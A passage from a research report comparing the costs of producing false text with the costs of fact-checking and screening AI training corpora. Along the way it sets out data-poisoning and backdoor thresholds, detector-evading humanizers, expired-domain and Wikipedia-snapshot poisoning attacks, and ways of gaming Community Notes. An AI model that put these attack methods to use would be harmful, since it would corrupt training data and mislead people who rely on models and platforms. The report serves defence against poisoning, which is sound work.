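2. Search for evidence on each claim.
3. Compare the sources, which may disagree or may all have copied the same mistake.
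4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open.
5. If the claim is still open, ask an expert or somebody with unpublished records, such as the water company's chemist.

Searching for evidence takes a lot of work because most of what turns up doesn't help. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims that chatbots had made when asked about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Software collected 10,011 pages that might help, and the annotators relied on 667 of them.

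AI checkers also lose much of their accuracy when they have to find the evidence themselves. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) cites earlier systems that judged 54% to 73% of claims correctly under this condition, and more than 81% when given evidence that people had selected.

Asking experts and agreeing on a verdict add to the labour. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that fact-checkers at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia consult specialists in the field, and that three people take part in each verdict.

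A writer who doesn't care about the truth doesn't have to check anything. One machine-written article in *VEX-Bench* reported that American employers had added 151,000 jobs in February 2024. The model could produce that number in a fraction of a second. To refute it, the checker had to find the government's report for that month, which gives 275,000. An honest reporter would have had to look the number up too, so writers avoid much of this work by not caring about the truth, and they could do that without a language model.

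### What an AI agent charges

*VEX-Bench* gives the most detailed prices. It used 60 topics from recent news in six fields, including health, finance and politics. It prompted each of seven models in seven ways, both to invent an article on every topic and to distort a real one. The total of 5,880 articles includes those the models refused to write, but the costs cover only those they wrote.

An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then checked the articles. It listed the claims, people and organisations in them, searched for each, opened the pages it found and copied the relevant passages word for word. It could call a claim refuted only if it had found explicit evidence against it.

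| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Average | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

Web searches account for 11.46 of the 17.86 cents, or about two-thirds, and the agent's own reading and reasoning for the other 6.40.

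The cost of checking an article hardly depends on which model wrote it, but the cost of writing one varies more than thirtyfold between models. The unit ratio of 169 is therefore high mostly because Grok is cheap. An attacker who switched from Gemini to Grok would raise the ratio from 3.6 to 169 but save only about 4 cents an article, less than the price of placing one comment.

### What makes an article hard to check

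The researchers also had GPT-5.2 score each article from 1 to 5 on five measures:

- **Checkability:** how many specific claims the article makes that evidence could refute.
- **Harm:** how much damage would follow if people believed it.
- **Source credibility:** how much authority it borrows by naming institutions, reports and experts.
- **Imposter legitimacy:** how closely it imitates real journalism.
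- **Verification cost:** how much work a check would take, from under a minute to several expert consultations that may settle nothing.

GPT-5.2 saw only the text, and the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its scores roughly matched those of human annotators. The scores therefore describe how an article looks to an editor deciding what to check. But articles that seemed to have more authoritative sources did not have noticeably better-supported claims. The scores for verification cost were more informative, because the agent more often found too little evidence when they were high.

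In the invented articles, models tended to combine real institutions with people who do not exist. Depending on the model, between 52% and about 90% of the institutions were real, but only 5% to 36% of the people and 2% to 6% of the contact details. This mixture slows checking, because a search can confirm within seconds that the Federal Reserve exists but can't confirm that a particular economist doesn't. The checker has to keep looking until it seems safe to stop. However, each model reused a few of its invented names, and fake telephone numbers often began with Washington's area code followed by 555. Someone who knows these patterns can spot some of the articles without checking any claims.

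Real names are also weak evidence that a document is true. In the article with the false job figures, the agent checked nine people, institutions and contact details and found that all were real, but only one of the article's five claims held up.

Distorted versions of real articles are harder to catch because much of the text remains true. For six of the seven prompting methods, the agent found support for more than half the claims in these versions. Someone who checks only two or three claims could easily miss the false ones.

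### Would a developer pay 18 cents?

The researchers priced each search at 2.5 cents, SerpAPI's retail rate. A developer with its own search engine or a large archive of web pages could probably search for less. At a tenth of that price, the average check would cost about 7.5 cents and the ratio would be about 5. If searching cost nothing, the ratio would still be 4.4, because the agent has to read what it finds.

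But the 17.86-cent check was fairly quick. Searches cost 2.5 cents each, so 11.46 cents pays for fewer than five. The agent was instructed to extract 10 to 20 claims, so it must have found fewer or used one search to check several. A separate search for each of 10 to 20 claims would cost 25 to 50 cents, not counting the cost of the agent's reading.

The biggest possible saving comes from checking a claim once and applying the result to every article that repeats it. At the average prices, a check costs as much as writing about 12 articles, so once an attacker has written 13 articles that make the same claim, the writing has cost more than the check. An attacker would usually need many more than 13 for a model to learn the claim. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, planting a belief usually took at least 2,000 documents, which would cost $29 to write.

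This works only if the developer can recognise the same claim in different words. Meta extends a fact-checker's verdict to identical and nearly identical posts, but generally not to posts that make a similar claim, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true, according to its *How fact-checking works*. The British charity Full Fact has tools that match new claims to its earlier checks, according to its *Who we are*. A developer choosing training text can probably match more loosely than Meta, since a mistake loses the developer only a page, while a mistake by Meta wrongly labels somebody's post. Matching does not help against a backdoor that makes no factual claim, or against an attacker who puts a different falsehood in every article.

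### Accuracy and price

A cheap check is of little use if its verdict is wrong. Chen and colleagues turned the published guidelines of the French news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions for AI checkers, then tested the checkers on 491 claims, each with four possible verdicts. They supplied a collection of documents to search, so the prices below include only the use of the model.

| Checker | Cost per claim (cents) | Accuracy |
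|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.07 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with the guidelines | 0.43 | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.11 | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o with the guidelines | 7.03 | 74.8% |

The most expensive checker cost about 100 times as much as the cheapest and was right about 5 percentage points more often. On a different set of 199 claims, where the checkers had to search the open web, the best one scored only 62.9%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But they still make mistakes when they are given the evidence. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which models summarised a document they had been given. The latest models of four American developers, including OpenAI and Google, added unsupported claims at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, 5.6%.

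Stricter checking can also reject true claims. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested the claim that 52% of Nigerians lived in cities. The checker without the guidelines accepted it because other estimates were close. The checker with the guidelines required statistics for the exact year, could not find them and wrongly classified the claim as having too little evidence.

Suppose a developer checks a million suspicious documents, of which 100,000 are false. If the checker is right 75% of the time, it would catch 75,000 false documents and wrongly reject 225,000 true ones, so three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. At 95% accuracy, it would catch 95,000 false documents and wrongly reject 45,000 true ones, or about a third of its rejections. At 18 cents a document, the developer would pay $180,000 in either case.

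### Claims that nobody can settle

*VEX-Bench*'s agent could use only the public web, so it could not settle claims that depend on unpublished data or an expert's opinion, but trying to check them still cost money. Human checkers also fail to settle some claims. The annotators employed by Niwa and colleagues had at least one page of possible evidence for all but two of the 1,913 claims, yet 29% of the claims remained unresolved. Another 9% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

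Each claim cost about $7.50 to check. Only 62% received a verdict of supported or refuted, so each definite answer cost about $12. For the other 38%, the developer would still have to decide whether to keep the text.

### Human fact-checkers

At $7.50 a claim, an article with ten claims would cost $75 to check, about 5,000 times the average cost of writing an article. The $7.50 covers three independent opinions, so a single annotator might cost about a third as much.

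Readers without professional training are cheaper. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used AI tools to check an article based on data. They took 24 minutes on average and reached six verdicts each. At $15 an hour, each person's check of the article costs about $6. This figure does not measure how often they were right.

Older figures allow a very rough estimate of what a professional check costs. Nieman Lab put Facebook's spending on American fact-checking in 2019 at around $2 million, which it called a generous estimate. Tech Policy Press' *Meta dropped fact checking because of politics* cites a count of 302 American checks of Facebook content in January 2020. If that was a typical month, Facebook paid about $550 a check, which is what it now costs to write 38,000 articles. Facebook's payments may not have covered the whole cost of the work, but the work also included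 writing an article to explain each verdict, which a developer wouldn't need.

The checks were also slow. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, completed only 9 of its 54 checks that month within a day of the post appearing, and fewer than half within a week. Such delays matter a great deal on social media and in retrieval, but less for training, which is much slower.

The profession is also small. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), three-quarters of the organisations surveyed had budgets below $500,000 and 38% had cut staff during the year. If each of the 437 projects spent $500,000 a year on checks at $550 each, they could complete about 400,000 checks a year. At that rate, they would need two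 and a half years to check the million suspicious documents in the example.

*Fact-check?* (2026) draws on a database of 118,112 claims that 39 organisations checked in English between 1995 and 2025. A language model could write that many articles for about $1,700 at the average price per article in *VEX-Bench*.

Fact-checkers already use some of this capacity on falsehoods made with AI. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that four of the checks the charity published in November 2024 covered material it suspected involved AI, compared with at least 27 in October 2025.

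A developer could use existing fact-checks to recognise well-known falsehoods, but they would be little use for judging ordinary pages. Fact-checkers choose claims that could do harm, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains, and do not publish the results of every investigation. According to *Fact-check?*, only 8% of professional verdicts in the database found the claim true. The checks therefore contain few examples of accurate text, and they are unlikely to cover a local subject such as one town's water.

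### Volunteers and machine-written submissions

Many institutions rely on unpaid people to do their checking. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, warn that somebody could flood a scientific conference with machine-written papers without expecting reviewers to accept any of them. The aim would be to help other papers get in. Many conferences accept a fairly constant share of submissions, so more submissions mean more places. If reviewers reject all the fakes, the share of real papers they accept rises to

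a(1 + M/H)

where a is the usual acceptance rate, M is the number of machine-written papers and H is the number of human ones. With a rate of 25%, 10,000 human papers and 2,000 fakes, the conference accepts 3,000 papers. All of them are human, so the rate for human authors rises to 30%.

The paper cites a cost of $2.33 to generate a manuscript with GPT-4o, and estimates that submitting it automatically would cost less than a dollar. Generating and submitting the 2,000 fakes would cost at most $6,700. Participants in *FactReview* (2026) took an average of 95.6 minutes to review a paper without help. If three people reviewed each fake at that speed, the reviews would take nearly 9,600 hours in total.

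This flood of papers is only a prediction so far. Shan and colleagues submitted one machine-written paper to test whether the process worked, then withdrew it. They recommend that conferences change their policies and incentives instead of relying mainly on software to detect fakes. For example, a conference could remove the reason for this attack by no longer aiming for a constant acceptance rate.

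AI can also save reviewers time. Participants who had a report from the *FactReview* system finished in 24.8 minutes and found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without it. The model calls cost $3.20 per paper, and the total rose to $14.40 when the system also ran the paper's experiments. The $3.20 is only slightly more than the $2.33 for writing a fake. Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time.

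Volunteers on other projects have already had to deal with large amounts of machine-written text. At the end of January 2026, curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because too many machine-written reports described flaws that did not exist. The change gave people less reason to send false reports. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete plainly unreviewed chatbot output without the usual discussion. Signs of such output include references to works that don't exist and remarks that the chatbot addressed to its user. Checking for these signs takes much less time than checking a whole article.

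### The price of manipulating a crowd

Social media companies have tried to make checking cheaper by asking their users to do it. In X's Community Notes system, users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, so a large group of like-minded users can't get a note displayed without support from others.

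An attacker can try to imitate that agreement with accounts that appear to hold different opinions. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on X's public data from January 2025, without touching the live system. Up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median would have needed fewer than ten extra ratings to pass the main test for display. The paper estimates the cost at about $30.50 a note, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts at $3 a month each. That is about four times the price of checking one claim in the Japanese study, and far less than the roughly $550 for a professional fact-check.

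The $30.50 covers only the central part of the scoring system. X also looks for accounts that rate notes in suspiciously similar patterns, so reusing the same ten accounts is risky. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes and have an interest in its reputation, but they also had the access to fix the weakness. X now calculates a second score from the ratings of contributors it asked to rate the note, and it can block the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000 a note, and nobody at X would have to check a claim.

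## What it costs to screen a whole corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training Olmo 3 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about $2.75 million worth of computing, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip. The training text included 3.15 billion web pages. Verifying each page at *VEX-Bench*'s average of 17.86 cents would have cost about $563 million, or about 200 times as much as training the model.

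Developers therefore screen their data, mainly to save computing. The A.X K2 team had 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than it had the computing to train on. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team ranked documents by educational value, and in later stages also by difficulty, to get the most out of each hour of training. Any protection such filters give against false text is a by-product.

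### From block lists to language models

Some screening tools cost more than a thousand times as much per document as others, so developers run the cheap ones first.

A site block list costs almost nothing, because software only has to look up each page's address. It removes all pages from sites that somebody has already identified, and only those pages. Olmo 3's list covers spam and adult sites.

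Rules about length, symbols and repetition cost little more. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that calculating a simple statistic, such as a readability score, for 10 billion tokens cost between 70 cents and $1.80, while training even a very small model on the same text took about 84 GPU-hours. These rules catch junk but not well-written falsehoods. Still, together with the block list and a filter that kept only English, they cut Olmo 3's collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, which left much less for the more expensive tools to process.

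Olmo 3's developers then removed duplicates. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. After the developers also removed near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that deduplicating a small corpus about manufacturing took roughly 310 processor-hours and 3.6 GPU-hours, compared with 408 GPU-hours for training.

An attacker can get around this step by having a language model write each version from scratch. Olmo 3's method also keeps only the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies. An attacker could therefore copy a true report, change one number and repost it, and the altered copy might replace the original in the corpus.

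Small quality classifiers come next. The usual program, fastText, scores a page by its words and short phrases. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and simple explanations from a Reddit forum. The examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages. A chatbot's false article about water looks a lot like the good examples. The developers also repeated documents from the highest-scoring groups during training, so the model might be trained on a fluent falsehood several times.

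Larger classifiers take word order into account, but most still measure something like educational value, so a lesson with a factual error can still score well. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), scoring 15 trillion tokens takes 80 processors about 1,000 hours with fastText, or about 6,000 H100-hours with a larger classifier.

A developer can also have a language model read every document. Essential AI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports that this took about 90,000 GPU-hours. One category is technical correctness, which is as close as any of these tools comes to a test of truth. It helped the company assemble a collection of mathematics, where a mistake may be visible on the page. But nothing on the page about the town's water shows that the lead reading is invented, and such a small model is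 unlikely to have learned the real one.

A bigger model would recognise more falsehoods. It would do best on claims that contradict well-known facts, which are already the most expensive to plant, and worst in data voids. It would also be expensive to run, because reading a text takes about a third as much computing as training a model of the same size on it. Developers tend to use large models only on samples. *DataOrchestra* (2026), for example, describes using a 235-billion-parameter model to check 700,000 documents for errors introduced by automatic rewriting.

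The table shows the estimated cost of running each tool on the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates. The estimates assume 800 tokens per document, $2 per GPU-hour and 5 cents per processor-hour, the last based on the prices in *Beyond Random Sampling*.

| Tool | Cost per million documents | Cost for 9.7 billion | Share of Olmo 3's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
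| One simple statistic | 6 to 14 cents | $500 to $1,400 | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| Small quality classifier | 21 cents | $2,100 | 0.08% |
| Larger classifier | 64 cents | $6,200 | 0.2% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | $7.60 | $74,000 | 2.7% |
| Language model, 32 billion parameters | $100 | $960,000 | 35% |
| Verification by an AI agent | $178,600 | $1.7 billion | 63,000% |

The price for the small language model is close to the $10 per million documents in the invented example near the start. The shares would be lower for a model bigger than Olmo 3, since training costs rise with model size and screening costs don't. They can be much higher for tiny models. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that choosing the data for a model with under a billion parameters took 6,800 GPU-hours, about 15% of the total, mostly to estimate how much different texts improved the model.

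### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) gives the best public account of a staged filter and its cost. The researchers tested whether filtering could produce a model that knew little about biology relevant to weapons and would be hard to teach that biology, even for someone with a full copy of the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

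The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "canarypox virus" and "phage library", which a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the corpus. They made up 91.58% of the documents for the main phase of training and 90.64% for the final phase. A classifier then judged the rest, except in some versions where the researchers dropped them.

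The researchers estimate that building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About 70% of that went into preparing the filter, mainly by having language models write and label examples. A developer could reuse this work for later models.

However, the paper also reports that the filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. At $2 an hour, filtering cost about $5,800 and training about $31,000, so filtering cost about 18% as much as training. The chips were presumably idle or underused for much of the run. Better software could bring the figure closer to 0.83%, but a developer who budgets for 0.83% may underestimate the cost.

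The filter worked fairly well. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted biology, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and a model trained with both filter stages throughout scored 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered the score from 36% to 26%, which is close to guessing. The filtered model averaged slightly higher than the unfiltered one on general tests. Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. But they could still use the information when somebody supplied it with the question, so the filter gives no protection when a model can retrieve the information.

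O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models even more ignorant by planting falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. This didn't help, and in some cases the models' scores on the unwanted biology went up. The researchers suspect that errors invented separately for each paper did not form a coherent false belief. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that false documents work better when they agree with one another.

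### Why a subject is easier to filter than a falsehood

A paper about modifying a virus contains words that rarely appear elsewhere. But true and false pages about a town's water both contain "lead", "sample" and "micrograms", and may differ only in a number or the word "not". Neither a list of terms nor a classifier that counts the words on a page can tell them apart.

Filtering by subject can also tolerate more mistakes. In tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on target. More than a third of the test documents were targets, so the percentage would be far lower on the ordinary web, where targets are rarer. The researchers could accept this because they wanted to keep the subject out of the model's training, and removing a true paper served that purpose as well as removing a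 false one. A developer who dropped every page about the town's water would keep out the story about lead, but would also leave the model with no information about the town's water.

Filters that remove smaller pieces of text discard less useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. With this filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to become as good at medicine as one trained on unfiltered data. The filter worked even with imperfect labels, and its classifiers took a small fraction of the computing used for pretraining. But medicine is also a subject that a filter can recognize from the words used.

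Filtering has worked less well against toxic language than against biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a general tendency from almost anywhere. A planted falsehood also comes from a small number of documents. If a developer knew that somebody was spreading a story about lead in a particular town, it could filter for that story as it would for biology, then verify the few hundred pages that mention it for less than $100. But the developer has no way of finding out which of the many claims in its corpus to check like this.

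### Detectors of machine-written text

Since language models make false text cheap to produce, a developer might try to remove machine-written text instead. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, because models tend to choose likely words. Binoculars, for example, divides a text's perplexity by a score for how poorly one model's predictions match another's. Others, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also describe detectors that have a language model rewrite the text and count the changes, since models change machine-written text less than human text.

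Cost is not the main obstacle to screening a whole corpus. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram, an AI-text detector, at about 30 pages a second. If one GPU costing $2 an hour can run at that speed, screening a million pages costs about $18.

False positives are a bigger problem, though the best detectors now produce very few. Visokay and colleagues set the open version to flag 1% of the human-written text in a benchmark, then ran it on pages Common Crawl had archived before 2022, when hardly any machine-written text was online. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language, apparently because of the layout of some sites. Pangram 4, the commercial version, flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. In a test described in *IdeaLens* (2026), it flagged none of 10,000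 pages from 2019.

Detectors catch less machine-written text when the model was rewriting existing text. Perrone and Romano tested five detectors on text from four small open models, allowing each detector to flag 1% of human text. The two best caught 91% to 94% of the text that came directly from a model, and 78% to 83% after the same model had rewritten it. They caught only 15% to 31% when a model had rewritten a human's text. The last result matters for false articles because DC Weekly's operators used a model to rewrite existing articles.

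Ordinary paraphrasing no longer defeats the better detectors, but rewriting tools built for the purpose do. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cites a model trained to evade detection, and at the 1% setting, detectors caught an average of 0.1% of its output. Companies also sell such tools, known as humanizers. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used an open humanizer to rewrite AI drafts based on American government text. With 5% false positives allowed, four detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the rewritten drafts. A newer general-purpose model, Jev, caught 57%, but at its default setting it also classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

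Wang and colleagues found that humanizers also damage facts. Each of the 11 commercial tools they tested changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. This hardly matters to an attacker, but an honest writer who uses a humanizer to avoid a false accusation may publish an error that was not in the draft.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be a poor filter for falsehood, because so much sound text is now machine-written. From a sample of 5.1 million pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and the overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. These pages include text such as a leaflet that a nurse wrote and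 a chatbot polished. A developer who removed all these pages would lose about a quarter of the archive and still keep every falsehood that a human wrote without AI.

### How many false documents remain

Suppose a batch of a million documents contains 1,000 false ones, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 10,890 documents, of which 900 (about 8%) are false and 9,990 are sound. Most of the flags are mistakes because the batch contains 999 sound documents for every false one.

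Verifying only the flagged documents would cost about $1,945, compared with $178,600 for the whole batch. Screening would add $7.60 at Essential AI's price. The table shows how the result changes with the filter. The last row assumes that 24% of the documents, including all the false ones, are machine-written.

| Filter | Documents flagged | Share of them false | Cost of verifying them | False documents missed |
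|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,890 | 8% | $1,945 | 100 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 50,850 | 1.8% | $9,082 | 100 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,490 | 4.8% | $1,874 | 500 |
| Perfect detector of machine-written text | 240,000 | 0.4% | $42,864 | 0 |

No published filter for falsehood in general comes near the performance in the first row, though a filter for a known subject or known sites might. The last column also assumes that verification never fails. If the verdicts were right only 75% of the time, as with the best AI checkers in Chen and colleagues' test, 225 of the 900 false documents in the first row would go back into the corpus, bringing the total left there to 325.

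Judging by the poisoning experiments, 100 remaining documents look safe, but attackers can plan for the filter. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, and planting a belief usually took at least 2,000. To have 250 documents left after a filter that catches 90%, attackers need to get 2,500 as far as the filter. At the earlier price of $1.27 for each comment that survives the ordinary filters, this raises their cost from about $320 to $3,200.

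The batch is also a tiny part of a corpus. For all 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's training text, verifying the flagged documents in the first row would cost about $6.1 million, more than twice the cost of the model, and 315,000 false documents would remain. Most would probably be unrelated to one another, and the model might learn little from them. The danger comes from any group of several hundred or several thousand that make the same claim.

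### What the filters throw away

A developer would probably drop the flagged documents rather than pay $6.1 million to verify them. It would then lose about 31 million sound pages, or 1% of the total. Olmo 3's developers had already left out about two-thirds of the web pages that remained after they removed duplicates, so losing another 1% may not seem like much.

The loss may become more serious as computing gets cheaper. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on filtered web text with models trained on the whole unfiltered pool. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little computing and the best with enough. The comparison measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they had learned falsehoods. If the pattern holds for the largest models, developers will have a reason to loosen their quality filters, which also remove most planted comments.

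Screening also removes far more than 1% of the pages written by or for some groups. Olmo 3's language filter drops every page it does not recognise as English. The open version of Pangram would have removed more than a quarter of the human-written pages that combine English with another language. *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites a 2023 finding that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native speakers of English. Today's best detectors probably do better, but a developer that picks a cheaper one may not notice whose pages it is removing.

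Filters against offensive language have a similar bias. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies of it, including Xu and colleagues' *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Words that members of a minority use about themselves often appear in insults too, so a filter based on those words removes both kinds of text.

Any filter that compares a page with most other pages risks rejecting new findings. In 2015, researchers correctly reported dangerous amounts of lead in the tap water of Flint, Michigan, while officials still insisted the water was safe. If a language model had checked those early reports against the rest of the available text, rejecting them would have been reasonable.

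Mistakes of this kind can also help attackers, because they make data voids worse. Suppose the 50 true pages about the town's water combine English and Spanish, and a developer drops every page that the open version of Pangram flags. At the error rate that Visokay and colleagues measured, about 36 of the 50 would be left. An attacker whose pages get past the detector would then need only 36 pages, instead of 50, to make up half of the model's training text on the subject.

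## What it costs to know where a document came from

A filter judges a page by its words. A developer can also look for its provenance, which is evidence of where a document came from and whether anyone has altered it. This is attractive because one decision about a source covers everything it publishes. Verifying DC Weekly's 22,889 articles individually would cost about $4,100 at *VEX-Bench*'s average price. Having someone who earns $15 an hour spend an hour investigating the site and then block it would cost $15, or less than a tenth of a cent per article.

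Knowing exactly where a page came from does not establish whether it is true. A named doctor wrote the fraudulent paper on the MMR vaccine, and *The Lancet* published it. In Flint, officials said under their own names that the water was safe, and a resident who posted the opposite under a false name would have been correct.

Readers cannot reliably tell where a text came from by reading it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to judge news fragments. They recognised 58.4% of the machine-written fragments, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 44.6% of the accurate machine-written ones. They were better at spotting false news, at 68.1%, though they seemed to get worse at this as they judged more fragments. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, and text from current models is probably harder to recognise.

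### The kinds of check

| Check | Who pays | Does it work on plain text? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the site | The developer, or whoever compiles the list | Yes | Trusted sites publish some false pages |
| Licensed text | The developer | Yes | Too expensive for a whole corpus |
| Archives from before language models | Almost nobody, since they already exist | Yes | Out of date |
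| Comparing snapshots of a page | The developer or the archive | Yes | New pages have no earlier snapshot |
| Content hashes | The dataset's maintainer, then each downloader | Yes | Harmless changes break the match |
| Signed credentials | The publisher or AI company | Only while they stay attached | Copying the words leaves them behind |
| Watermarks | The AI company | Yes, if the text is long enough | Rewriting removes them, and some models add none |

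Blocking a site by reputation is cheap once somebody has found it. An investigation costs the defender $15, less than the roughly $100 an attacker needs for a new domain name and hosting. Finding the site among millions of others is expensive. A developer could instead admit only approved sites, but investigating just the 668,523 sites in specification.website's sample would cost about $10 million, more than three times what it cost to train Olmo 3. A site's reputation is also tied to its domain name, which can change owners. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers already buy expired domain names for the trust that people and software still place in them.

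A publisher that licenses its text can send articles straight from its own system, so nobody can change them on the way, and the developer knows whom to hold responsible. At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, licensing as many pages as Olmo 3 used would cost $31.5 million, or 11 times as much as training the model. Licences therefore make more sense for a small amount of valuable text.

Common Crawl's archives from before 2022 are free and contain hardly any machine-written text, and new attackers can't add to them. But they also contain every older falsehood the crawler collected, and a model trained only on them would have no information about last year's water tests.

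Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This cannot help with pages the crawler has never visited before, which made up about a third of Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. Pages also change without tampering, and Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much they may change between visits, so a large change is weak evidence of tampering.

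### An attack that cost $60

In at least one case, checking where data came from has cost less than producing false data. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption for the image at that address. Anyone who trains on one has to download the images, perhaps years after somebody compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the listed address.

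Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The buyer could not change the captions, but changing the images was enough. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains to count visitors, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

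The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each image's address, and the downloader discards any image whose hash does not match. A hash made with SHA-256, the standard method, takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for all of LAION-400M would fit into about 13 gigabytes. Calculating them adds little work if the maintainer is downloading the images anyway.

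Hash checks cost almost nothing, but they only work if dataset maintainers publish hashes and downloading programs check them. The maintainers of six datasets published hashes after the researchers warned them, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular downloading program. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes, though. Two older face datasets had them, but nearly all the programs people used to download those datasets didn't check them.

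Hash checks also discard sound data, a loss counted as L in the earlier formula. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Strict checking would throw away the other 1.8 million, though most had probably just been resized or saved in another format. The defence is therefore clearly cheaper than the attack only for a developer that can spare those images.

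Text corpora mostly avoid the problem because Common Crawl and others distribute the text itself. A hash can still confirm that Motif's developer, for example, received exactly the corpus NVIDIA released, but it doesn't help if the water article was already in that corpus.

Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, on Wikipedia, that hashes would not stop. Wikipedia releases snapshots of its articles for others to download. Software copies the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a particular article. A false edit made just before then may enter the snapshot, and it stays there even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would get in if account bans and editing limits did not stop them. Estimates for other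 languages ranged from about 1% to 25%.

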